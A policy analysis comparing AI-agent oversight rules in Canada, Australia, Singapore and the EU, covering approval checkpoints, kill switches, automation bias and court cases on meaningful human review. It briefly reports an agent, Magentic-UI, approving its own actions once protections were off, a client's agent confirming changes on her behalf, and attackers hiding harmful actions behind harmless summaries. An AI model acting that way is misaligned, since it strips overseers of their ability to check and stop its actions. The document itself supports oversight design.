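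A department could put a checkpoint before the agent sends a letter or closes a file. The requirement for human involvement during the process at Levels III and IV allows this, but the score doesn't help the department choose which steps need a checkpoint. Unlike the assessments that Australia and Singapore have written with agents in mind, the 2025 questionnaire has no questions about which actions an agent may take on its own or whether someone can stop it partway. It does include a question about whether the system will connect to other IT systems, but the answer would be "yes" both for an agent that can only read a tenant's record and for one that can delete it.

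Agents are also easy to change, since a developer can give one a new tool or instruction in minutes. A department has to update its assessment when the system's functionality or scope changes, so somebody has to recognise that such an edit is a change of function and reopen the questionnaire. This should be obvious when an agent that could only draft letters can now send them. A reworded instruction that makes the agent quicker to mark files as incomplete might look like routine maintenance, even though it could affect more applicants.

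The directive doesn't cover all agents. A coding agent that maintains the benefit's database makes no administrative decisions about clients, so the department doesn't have to assess it under these rules, even though one wrong command could delay thousands of payments.

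## Australia's and Singapore's assessments of AI agents

Officials using Australia's AI impact assessment tool rate each kind of risk separately, and the highest rating applies to the whole use. Canada's assessment instead adds up points, so low scores on some questions can offset a serious risk on another. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the government on digital policy, maintains the Australian tool and added guidance on AI agents in June 2026. Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published a separate framework for agents in January 2026 and updated it in May.

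A hypothetical case helps to compare the two countries' assessments. A government benefits office wants an agent that answers clients' questions in a chat window. The agent can also read a client's record and amend it when she moves house, opens a new bank account or starts a new job.

### Which uses Australia assesses

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), a use of AI is in scope if it meets any of five conditions:

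- Its use, misuse or failure could do more than insignificant harm to people, communities, organisations or the environment.
- It will materially influence administrative decisions that affect them.
- The public could deal with it directly, or feel significant effects from it, without human review.
- Its design involves personal, sensitive or security-classified information.
- The Digital Transformation Agency has directed that it counts as an elevated risk.

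The benefits agent meets the first four conditions, but a grammar checker would usually meet none of them. The condition about harm covers more than Canada's directive does, because it also applies to a coding agent that maintains the payments database.

Officials check a new use against these conditions during the design phase and finish the assessment before the system goes live, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. They have until 15 December 2026 to start this for new uses and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones, so it is too early to judge how well the tool works.

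The Digital Transformation Agency's *Testing an impact assessment tool for AI use cases* describes the main trial so far, which piloted an earlier draft from September to November 2024. Staff from 21 government agencies volunteered to try it. Some of their feedback concerned the form itself. They found its title confusingly similar to that of a national framework, and some wanted a digital version. Such comments help make the form usable, but they can't show whether the safeguards officials write into it catch errors.

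### One medium risk is enough

An assessing officer rates the likelihood and consequence of each kind of risk, then looks up the combination in a matrix. If people disagree about a rating or aren't sure, they must choose the higher one, whereas Canada's departments choose the lowest-scoring answer.

Suppose the benefits team rates the risk that the agent mishandles personal information as medium and every other risk as low. The overall rating is then medium. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Threshold assessment outcome* gives the officer three options: complete a full assessment, change the scope or function until every risk is low, or abandon the use. If every risk is low, the officer may recommend ending the assessment there, and a separate approving officer must review that recommendation.

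Changing the agent's scope is often the best of these options because it can remove a danger that somebody would otherwise have to watch for. The office could take away the agent's access to records and have it answer only from the published benefit rules. The agent could then no longer redirect a client's payments, though it could still give her wrong advice.

The rating has to describe the risk before the team adds any new safeguards, so the team can't lower it by promising safeguards, as a Canadian department can. But the rule has a gap. If the team redesigns the agent so that it only drafts amendments and an officer clicks to save each one, the team could call this a new safeguard, which leaves the rating at medium, or a different function, which might reduce it to low. If the approving officer accepts that the function is different, the office skips the full assessment, including its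 questions about training and overreliance, even though the design now depends on an officer noticing when a draft is wrong.

If the rating is high, a board or senior executive must also govern the use, the office must report it to the Digital Transformation Agency once it decides to deploy, and the use must be reviewed at least every 12 months. If the rating is medium, officials only have to consider whether such governance would help.

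### What the full assessment asks about people

The full assessment takes its main headings from Australia's AI Ethics Principles, including fairness, reliability and safety, contestability, and accountability. The principles are broad. For example, one is that AI systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment. The tool makes them more useful by having officials describe what they will do about each one.

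Its questions about intervention and training come under reliability and safety. Staff, monitors and affected people should be able to raise concerns about decisions the AI system assisted. Officials must create clear ways to report safety concerns, and should be ready to disengage the system quickly and safely if they find a problem they can't resolve. They can also record who has authority to start and stop the system. The guidance recommends spreading such roles among several people.

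Operators need training before they use the system, and the guidance gives a baseline for what they should be able to do:

- understand the system's limitations
- monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and errors
- recognise the tendency to rely on its outputs too much
- interpret the outputs correctly
- decide when to disregard, override or reverse them

This covers competence and part of authority, but the questions about operators leave out how many cases each person will review and how long she will have for each. A trained officer with 300 amendments to approve in a morning may understand automation bias and still approve them without checking.

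To reduce overreliance, the guidance suggests showing explanations and accuracy scores, alerting users when they accept a risky decision, and offering several options instead of a single output. The evidence on explanations is mixed, as the two meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues showed. More usefully, the guidance suggests studying how people behave with the system and checking whether the safeguards work, though it doesn't recommend measuring a detection rate.

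Contestability means people can challenge what the AI system did or contributed to. The guidance links it to procedural fairness, the legal principle that decision-making should be transparent and open to challenge. Under the guidance, officials who automate decisions should consider how a client could contest one. In the invented case, a client can dispute a lower payment only if she knows the agent changed her income figure. The office would therefore need to notify her of each change and give her somewhere to complain.

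An amendment to income might itself count as a decision if the payment changes automatically. The guidance warns that automating an administrative decision under an Act generally requires express authority in legislation, and tells officials to get legal advice. If the law names a particular decision-maker, that person may fail in their duty by relying on AI output without properly validating it. Before anyone considers the agent's error rate, legal advice could settle whether a human must decide on the amendment.

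### What the 2026 addendum adds for agents

The impact assessment tool applies to any kind of AI. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum* extends a separate technical standard to systems that plan and act on their own. The agency calls the whole document best-practice guidance, but it divides the criteria into those that government agencies "must" meet and those they "should" meet.

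| Subject | Agencies must | Agencies should |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Keep a person in or on the loop, review at key stages, and allow intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions | Provide human review and escalation rules at each decision point |
| Limits | Give each agent its own identity and only the access it needs | List each agent's tools, keep approvals for high-impact ones, and stop agents bypassing approvals |
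| Stopping and undoing | Set requirements for kill switches and design fail-safes such as automatic rollback | |
| Monitoring | Continuously monitor each agent's actions and its use of tools | Set up a central "control tower" that shows which agents are running and what risks they pose |

The strictest requirements concern limits, monitoring and the ability to step in. Approval before an agent acts is mostly recommended. A benefits office could therefore meet the compulsory oversight criterion with a person on the loop, who watches a dashboard while the agent changes bank details. The addendum's introduction gives this arrangement as its example of human oversight.

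Whether that is good enough depends on the action. If the agent misspells a street name, somebody can correct it the next day, but if it sends a month's rent to the wrong account, a person who sees the payment on a dashboard an hour later may be too late.

It is clearer what to monitor when an agent's limits are precise. The Digital Transformation Agency gives the example of an agent that isn't allowed to delete emails, audit logs or datasets, and says staff should check that it stays within its permissions. Software can detect an attempted deletion without judging whether it was sensible. This kind of monitoring wouldn't flag a wrong address, because that falls within the agent's permissions.

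The addendum also calls for explanations of how agents reach decisions, and suggests recording their reasoning by prompting them to "think step-by-step". A reviewer can read this reasoning, but it is still the agent's own account. For an amendment, the client's message and the old and new versions of the record would be better evidence.

### Singapore limits the agent first

IMDA's framework has four parts, according to MDDI, Singapore's digital ministry. First, organisations assess the risks and limit the agent's autonomy and access to tools and data. Second, they decide which checkpoints need human approval. Third, they apply technical controls, such as restricting the agent to approved services. Fourth, they give users the information and training to use the agent responsibly.

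Given the evidence on approval, it makes sense to put limits before checkpoints. If an agent can't delete records, no one needs to catch a wrong deletion. The company LatticeFlow AI has turned the framework into a list of controls. Its risk factors include how well the field tolerates errors, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, and how reversible its actions are. The company also notes that some jobs suit a fixed workflow better than an agent. For the benefits office, an ordinary web form might handle changes of address with less risk, while the agent answers questions and directs clients to the form.

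Once the office has set limits, it chooses the checkpoints. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that IMDA's framework has four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries the user has set. The *Singapore Consensus* is an international research agenda with more than 100 contributors, separate from the government's framework. Most approval schemes cover stakes and reversibility. The trigger for outlier behaviour is less common and could be useful. If the agent normally amends 20 records an hour and suddenly amends 400, each change might look harmless, but a pause would give someone a chance to find out why the rate jumped.

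Under Singapore's framework, organisations should counter automation bias with regular audits and real-time monitoring as well as checkpoints, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. The 20 May update added case studies and practices on automation bias, third-party agents and multi-agent systems, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that more than 60 companies gave feedback on it.

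To audit its approvals, the benefits office could plant 20 false amendments among a month's requests, set up so that they never reach a real record. If officers catch 11, the estimated detection rate is 55%, but with so few tests the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 77%. After six months at the same rate, with 66 of 120 caught, the range narrows to about 46% to 64%. A small office would therefore need months of tests to tell whether its reviewers were getting better or worse.

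### How firms build checkpoints

Bengio and colleagues describe three commercial products that already include checkpoints. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back so a person can change the details or add context. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool, under rules the organisation sets.

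The choice between these designs affects what a reviewer can do. If the benefits agent asks an officer to confirm a move to "40 Station Street" when the client wrote "14", an officer who can only accept or refuse has to block the change, while one with an edit button can correct the number. All three products require the agent to wait for an explicit decision, so they put the person in the loop for those steps.

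Firms also report problems with this approach. In their responses to a US government consultation, Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft argued that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Google DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to exploit approval fatigue by wearing reviewers down with requests or by hiding a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary. Most of these companies sell agents, and fewer prompts make their products more convenient, but the experiments with human reviewers also support their concerns.

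Bengio and colleagues describe a response called graduated autonomy, in which an organisation relaxes its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Reliability is hard to measure, however, because reviewers miss some errors. Suppose officers review 3,000 changes of address and correct 24, an apparent error rate of 0.8%. If they catch only 40% of errors, the agent actually made 60, a rate of 2%, and 36 of them are now in clients' records. An office that relaxed approval because of the 0.8% figure would be counting those 36 errors as correct changes.

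It would do better to check a random sample against independent evidence, such as clients' original messages. It would need to check about 3,000 changes carefully and find no errors to be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than one in 1,000 wrong. It might also have to start again when the supplier updates the model. Australian policy does address such updates, because officials must update an assessment when a use changes materially and should watch for changes the supplier makes.

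Bengio and colleagues also report that IMDA recommends running kill switches on a separate system that the agent can't alter, in a case study of the open-source agent OpenClaw. Magentic-UI approved its own actions once its protections were off, which shows why an agent shouldn't be able to alter its controls.

### When agents outpace their reviewers

Approval fatigue takes time to develop, but a review process can also fail immediately because the agent works faster than people can read. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this oversight saturation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for Australia's industry department. In their framework, it can occur whenever agents act faster than the people responsible can oversee them.

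Suppose the benefits agent handles 3,000 enquiries a day and one in five leads to an amendment. Two officers each have six hours for review, or 720 minutes in total.

| What the officers review | Amendments per day | Time available for each |
|---|---|---|
| Every amendment | 600 | 1.2 minutes |
| Only bank and income changes | 150 | 4.8 minutes |

If a proper check takes three minutes, the officers can do 240 a day. Reviewing everything would leave 360 amendments unchecked each day, and the backlog will create pressure to approve faster. Reviewing only bank and income changes would leave time to spare. Training wouldn't fix the problem with reviewing everything, because that arrangement can fail even when both officers are alert and careful.

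Using several agents makes this harder. Reid and colleagues point out that more agents produce more actions and messages, while the information needed to understand what happened may be scattered among them. Agents also tend to treat requests as already authorised. If one agent talks to clients and another edits records, the approval step should come right before the edit. Otherwise the second agent could do something different from what the officer approved.

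Some of these errors can be caught without a human reviewer. Suppose a client writes that she is moving next month. If the first agent passes on the free-text note "client has moved to 14 Station Street", the second may change the address at once and send her next letter to a flat she doesn't live in yet. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which agents exchange forms with fixed fields. If the form requires a moving date and the field is empty, the second agent stops and asks for it. This won't catch a date that the first agent filled in wrongly, but officers won't have to look for missing ones.

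Their report also warns organisations not to assume that they control every agent involved. A client might use her own AI agent to contact the benefits office. If the office asks her to confirm each change as a safeguard, her agent may click "yes" for her.

### Which of the benefits agent's actions need approval

The table applies both sets of guidance to the case. It takes Singapore's triggers from IMDA's framework and LatticeFlow AI's examples, and is based on the assumption that the Australian office has decided to go ahead after a full assessment.

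| Action | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the benefit rules | Monitoring | Monitoring |
| Reading a client's record to answer her question | Limited access and monitoring | Limited access and monitoring |
| Changing a phone number or address | Assessor's choice | Approval if the assessor considers the data sensitive |
| Changing a bank account | Intervention must be possible; approval advisable if the assessor considers this high-impact | Approval |
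| Changing income, and with it the payment | As for a bank account, plus legal advice on automating the decision | Approval |
| Deleting a record | As for a bank account, or no access to this function | Approval, or no access to this function |
| Suddenly amending far more records than usual | Monitoring and possible intervention | Approval before it continues |

Singapore's framework specifies more clearly than Australia's what needs approval, but in both countries the assessor has to decide what counts as sensitive, high-risk or irreversible. Even changing a client's phone number can be high-risk if the office sends login codes to that number, because someone who persuades the agent to change it could take over the client's account. The assessor can recognise this risk only by knowing how the office uses the number.

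Whether a change can be reversed also depends on timing. The office can change a bank account back in seconds, but it may never recover a payment that has gone to a stranger. If it waited two days before using each new account and alerted the client through her existing contact details, she could stop a false change before any money moved. The delay and alert might protect her better than an officer's approval, because she knows whether she asked for the change.

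Some of the categories can't be applied literally. LatticeFlow AI lists external communications as an example of irreversible actions that need approval. Every answer the benefits agent gives a client is an external communication, so an office that applied this literally would need an officer to approve all 3,000 conversations a day. A sensible assessor would let the agent answer routine questions and require approval only for messages with consequences, such as a notice that a payment will stop. But a routine answer that wrongly persuades a client not to apply can also cost her money, and she might never find out.

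The triggers also don't specify who should give the approval. The client is the best person to confirm that she lives at number 14, since an officer who sees only the agent's draft would mostly be guessing. An officer with her payslip is better placed to check her income, which she may have a reason to understate. The office can't rely on either the person typing or an officer reading the conversation to identify an impostor, so it would need proof of identity before the agent opens the record.

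## European law: designing for oversight and proving that it was meaningful

In Australia and Singapore, much depends on an assessor's judgement of which actions are risky. The European Union's AI Act leaves less to that judgement because it lists the high-risk uses and requires companies to design systems for those uses so that people can oversee them. The Act's oversight duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, but Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions made solely by automated means, has applied since 2018. Courts applying Article 22 have already had to decide whether a person played a real part in a decision.

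### How the Act decides which uses need oversight

According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system can be high-risk in two ways. First, it can be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law covers and an outside body has to check. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Second, it can serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* lists the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy.

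A software company might sell a French city council an agent that reads job applications, ranks the applicants and emails rejections. The agent is high-risk because sorting CVs is on the list of high-risk uses. The classification doesn't depend on a score, and it would stay the same even if an officer approved every rejection. According to Mondaq, the Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for.

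Classification depends on the intended purpose, but under the draft guidelines a supplier can't avoid the high-risk category by describing its product vaguely. A general-purpose assistant counts as high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Terms of service that forbid use in recruitment aren't enough if the advertisements show somebody sorting CVs. The guidelines also treat agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, so splitting the work between one agent that summarises applications and another that ranks them doesn't avoid the classification.

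The AI Act exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as a tool that checks a teacher's finished marking and flags grades out of line with her usual pattern. Suppliers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that a teacher may defer to such a tool and change a grade that was right. The Act's safeguards against automation bias cover only high-risk systems, so they wouldn't protect her pupils. Laux and Ruschemeier would make suppliers address automation bias before claiming the exemption. The council's agent wouldn't qualify for it, because the agent profiles people, and systems that do so in a listed use are always high-risk.

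### What Article 14 requires

The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Unlike Canada's rule for its two highest impact levels, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. An overseer who can watch and intervene may be enough. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the system must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

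The officer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do and monitor it for anomalies and faults. Suppose the council gets 400 applications and the agent shows her only the top 20. If it misreads foreign qualifications and ranks a good applicant 250th, she never sees that application. At four minutes each, reading the top 20 takes 80 minutes and reading all 400 takes nearly 27 hours. Reading a random tenth of the other 380 would take about two and a half hours and give her some chance of noticing the pattern.

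She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The duty is to make this awareness possible, which is easier than preventing the bias itself.

Next, she must be able to interpret the output correctly. She may read an applicant's score of 80 from the agent as an 80% chance of doing the job well. If it means that the applicant ranks above 80% of the others, about 80 of the 400 did at least as well, and the score may be weak evidence of whether any of them can do the job.

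The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A reversal only helps if it comes in time. If the council rejects an applicant by mistake, it can write to her again, but by then she may have taken another job. Holding the emails for two days would make reversal more useful.

Finally, she must be able to intervene, or to stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. For the council's agent, a safe state would mean sending no more emails and keeping a record of which applicants had already received one. She also needs enough time to press the button. According to The Parliament Magazine, the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its driver, 0.2 seconds before the collision.

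Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). But someone who closely resembles the suspect may fool both, so their mistakes probably aren't independent, and the true figure could be anywhere up to 20%. Requiring two confirmations also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each person wrongly rejects 10% of correct matches, again independently, both will confirm only 81% of them.

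EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the waiver could remove the protection where people most need it.

### The supplier's duties and the user's duties

Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the company that develops a system. Article 26 separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support". In the example, the software company has to build a screen that lets an officer see and reverse a rejection, and the council has to assign an officer who is able and allowed to do so.

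Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but tiredness, workload, training and accountability also affect how readily people defer to a system, and these depend largely on the deployer. The Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties. They think that the two articles, read together, also oblige deployers to deal with the causes they control. This reading is plausible, but a deployer could dispute it.

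Article 26 doesn't mention time. "Support" might include it, but the Act sets no limit on how many cases one person may review. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) criticise the Act for having no rules on how long oversight should last or how organisations should arrange it. A council could train its officer well and give her full authority, but still ask her to check 300 rejections a day.

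If the council builds the agent from a general-purpose assistant, it has both sets of duties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that becomes a provider by creating an agent to sift CVs. Under the 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the assistant's original supplier must tell the council about known limitations and failures and give it technical access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A council that ignored such a notice would have to design the oversight without this information or access.

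Some deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. The council has to do an assessment, while a supermarket that uses the same agent to hire cashiers does not. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

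The assessment covers how, how often and for how long the deployer will use the system, who might be affected and what harm they could suffer. It must also describe how the deployer will carry out human oversight according to the provider's instructions and what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The council could write that an officer reviews every rejection but leave out her caseload and the share of errors she catches. The council sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, but Article 27 doesn't require it to wait for approval.

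*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard, so national authorities could examine a use of AI more strictly before it starts. If that is right, France could require its councils to test whether their reviewers catch planted errors. It would have less freedom to add to AI providers' duties, which the paper describes as fully harmonised across the EU.

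### When the duties start, and what is still missing

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules. They left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
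| Systems already on the market or in use when the rules start | After a significant change in design | After a significant change in design |
| The same, but intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A supermarket that starts using a hiring agent in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet these requirements, provided the design doesn't change significantly. The council would have until August 2030 to meet them. Suppliers update agents often, so the supermarket's exemption may depend on whether a new model or tool counts as a significant change in design.

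Much of the detail on oversight is still missing. The EU's standards bodies are writing technical standards. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. The standard on human oversight remains a draft, dated September 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

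The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk are also a draft, and even the final version won't bind courts. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026. The Commission must also issue guidance on how to apply Articles 14 and 26, and that guidance matters more for the quality of review.

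The EU's AI Office has to produce a questionnaire template for the fundamental rights assessment. Regulia's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)*, a vendor's guide from before the postponement, reported that the office had not yet published one. The amended law sets no deadline for the template, but it says that deployers may reuse or refer to relevant parts of the impact assessment that data protection law already requires. Reusing them saves work, but a council that copies an old paragraph about "human review" will learn nothing new about its reviewers. The template would be a good place to require deployers to report reviewers' caseloads and detection rates.

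### SCHUFA: a score that decides in practice

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person keeps some safeguards under each exception. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can at least obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

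The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to put a person somewhere in the process and argue that the rule doesn't apply. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this argument in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a negative score. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained its method in broad terms but wouldn't reveal which factors it used or their weights. It said it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

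On that argument, the humans making the decision were the lender's staff. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court left the German court to decide whether national law validly allowed an exception.

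Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated when it depends heavily enough on the score, even if the person who signs it has real power to decide otherwise. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of 100 applicants with low scores, while another refuses 60 and lends to the other 40 after checking their payslips. The first bank clearly draws strongly on the score, while the second can better argue that its staff decide.

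This measures something different from the detection rate. If 98 of the 100 applicants would have defaulted, the first bank's staff might have made no mistakes, but the score would still have determined nearly every outcome. Article 22 gives people rights against automated decisions whether or not the decisions are accurate.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that SCHUFA's scoring probably isn't an AI system under the AI Act, so data protection law can cover a simple formula that the AI Act leaves out. A company could also meet its oversight duties under Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make decisions that count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

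### Uber: two reviewers who did not count

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case involving Uber, which had its own reviewers. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged possible fraud. The drivers wanted to know how Uber had reached those decisions, and the GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions.

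Uber replied that people had made the decisions to dismiss drivers. It said that staff on a specialist risk team examined the software's signals, and that at least two of them had to agree before the company dismissed a driver. A lower court had accepted this account in 2021.

The appeal court, however, found that Uber hadn't shown the human intervention to be much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had dismissed the drivers without hearing their side, and it hadn't established what the reviewers knew or what they had contributed to the decisions. The court treated the dismissals as automated and ordered Uber to explain them.

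On paper, Uber's procedure resembles the two-person rule for biometric identification. But two people who read the same fraud report may agree without either testing it. A driver could have given them new evidence, such as a road closure that explained a strange route. The court found only that Uber hadn't proved that people had made the decisions, not that the fraud signals were wrong.

An organisation that wants to show its human review was meaningful therefore needs records of what reviewers read, whom they spoke to, and which recommendations they changed and why. Such records are easier to keep from the start than to reconstruct for a court. Laux and Ruschemeier think an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person really made a decision, so it matters who has the burden of proof. The Uber drivers won largely because the company's evidence was too weak.

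### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies like these. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override an algorithm, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them depend on people reliably judging when an algorithm is wrong, which, according to the research, people usually can't do.

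If he is right, adding an overseer can make matters worse. A government that would struggle to defend a faulty risk score can present it as mere advice to an experienced official. The promise of human judgement makes the system acceptable, so it goes into use with its faults unfixed. When it harms somebody, the official who followed the advice can be blamed, although managers chose the system and a company designed it. M. C. Elish named this position in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), and Passi and Singh borrowed the term. In the council's case, the officer's name is on the rejection, but she didn't decide to hide 380 applicants from the screen.

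Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and give evidence that people can oversee it as the agency intends. The public or its representatives would then review this case and approve or reject it. The agency would have to prove its case before using the algorithm, whereas the Uber drivers had to go to court after losing their work.

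His general claim about people's abilities is a little too strong. Cardiologists usually spotted AMIE's invented findings, because they had the patient's records to compare them with. But the proposal doesn't depend on oversight always failing. An agency with evidence that its reviewers catch errors could present it, and one without it would have to run a test or find another safeguard. The European Commission's experiment on hiring and lending shows why a test is worthwhile, since professionals followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one, even after a warning.

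Public approval is a weaker part of the plan. A council may use dozens of systems, and few residents will read a technical justification for each one. A majority might also approve a system whose errors mostly affect a minority. An independent regulator could better judge whether a detection rate is credible, and elected representatives could decide whether the council should rank people by algorithm at all.

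The Act requires some of what Green wants. Providers must document and assess high-risk systems before selling them, and some deployers must do a fundamental rights assessment. But a deployer only has to describe its oversight and notify the regulator, neither of which requires evidence from its own reviewers.

### What a duty of awareness can achieve

Laux and Ruschemeier share Green's doubts about reviewers but see more potential in the law. Because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, they reject the weakest reading of the awareness duty, under which a provider only has to display a notice such as "people tend to rely too much on AI". They think a provider has to check whether its measures work, and that evidence that overseers still defer too readily to the AI could show that it has failed. A breach can lead to a substantial fine.

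Proving one would be difficult, however, because awareness is a state of mind and a single wrong approval could have many causes. Researchers usually establish automation bias through experiments with many decisions, and repeating such an experiment for a lawsuit would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time spent on each decision. If the council's officer approved 60 rejections in ten minutes, she averaged ten seconds each and can't have read the applications. But even if she had spent four minutes on each, the record wouldn't show that she had thought for herself.

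Proving automation bias also requires knowing what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. Three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the system misses the target. The overseer may still conclude that the process was fair, because with so few applicants, inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A court would find it hard to call that conclusion automation bias.

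A provider worried about fines might also overcorrect and fill the screen with warnings until overseers distrust good advice, which would raise the false-stop rate. The Act names automation bias but not the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including every relevant bias, so that companies would have to keep up as the evidence changes. This would help only if the standards turned research into specific steps, because "follow the latest research" is hard to enforce when studies disagree.

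### Requiring a test

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias might be the best measure, but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. Before the EU adopted the Act, a researcher writing in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised trials as part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. The researcher also asked lawmakers to acknowledge that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible. Article 14, as adopted, requires high-risk systems that people can effectively oversee, but doesn't prescribe randomised trials.

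A provider could run some tests with few participants. Suppose people catch 50% of errors with one interface and 70% with another. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, the provider would need about 93 judgements of wrong recommendations for each interface. If each participant saw 12 wrong recommendations, eight people per interface would be enough in principle, but in practice it would take more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Detecting small biases across many decisions takes far larger studies, as the Commission's experiment showed.

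A trial before sale would still test only the provider's part of the oversight. The software company might recruit alert volunteers and give them five minutes per applicant, while the council's officer has 30 seconds at the end of the day. It would make sense to split the testing between provider and deployer, as the duties are. The provider would show that people can catch errors with its interface, and the deployer would plant errors in its own workflow to see whether its staff catch them.

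### Dignity and the right to be heard

Some defenders of oversight think human review has value even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate. On this view, a decision about someone's job or benefits should come from a person who can consider her reasons and answer for the result. They think that treating her only as a set of data fails to respect her dignity, even if the system's prediction is correct.

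Corrêa and colleagues make two related arguments. The first is that a person can be held accountable because, unlike an AI system, they can be legally liable, compensate a victim and fear the consequences of a mistake. The second is about empathy. A teacher who sees a pupil's marks fall can talk to him, learn that he is caring for younger siblings, and give him more time or a different kind of assessment. A system that applied the same standard to everyone might predict his exam result correctly and still treat him unfairly.

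Green's criticism applies to the argument from accountability, because it is unfair to hold a person responsible for a decision she had no real chance to change. The argument from empathy is stronger, but it supports involvement like that of the teacher, who helps because she talks to the pupil and has the power to change what happens next. An officer who approves rejections without contacting anyone offers no understanding and little protection against errors. Uber's reviewers had the same weakness, since they never heard from the drivers.

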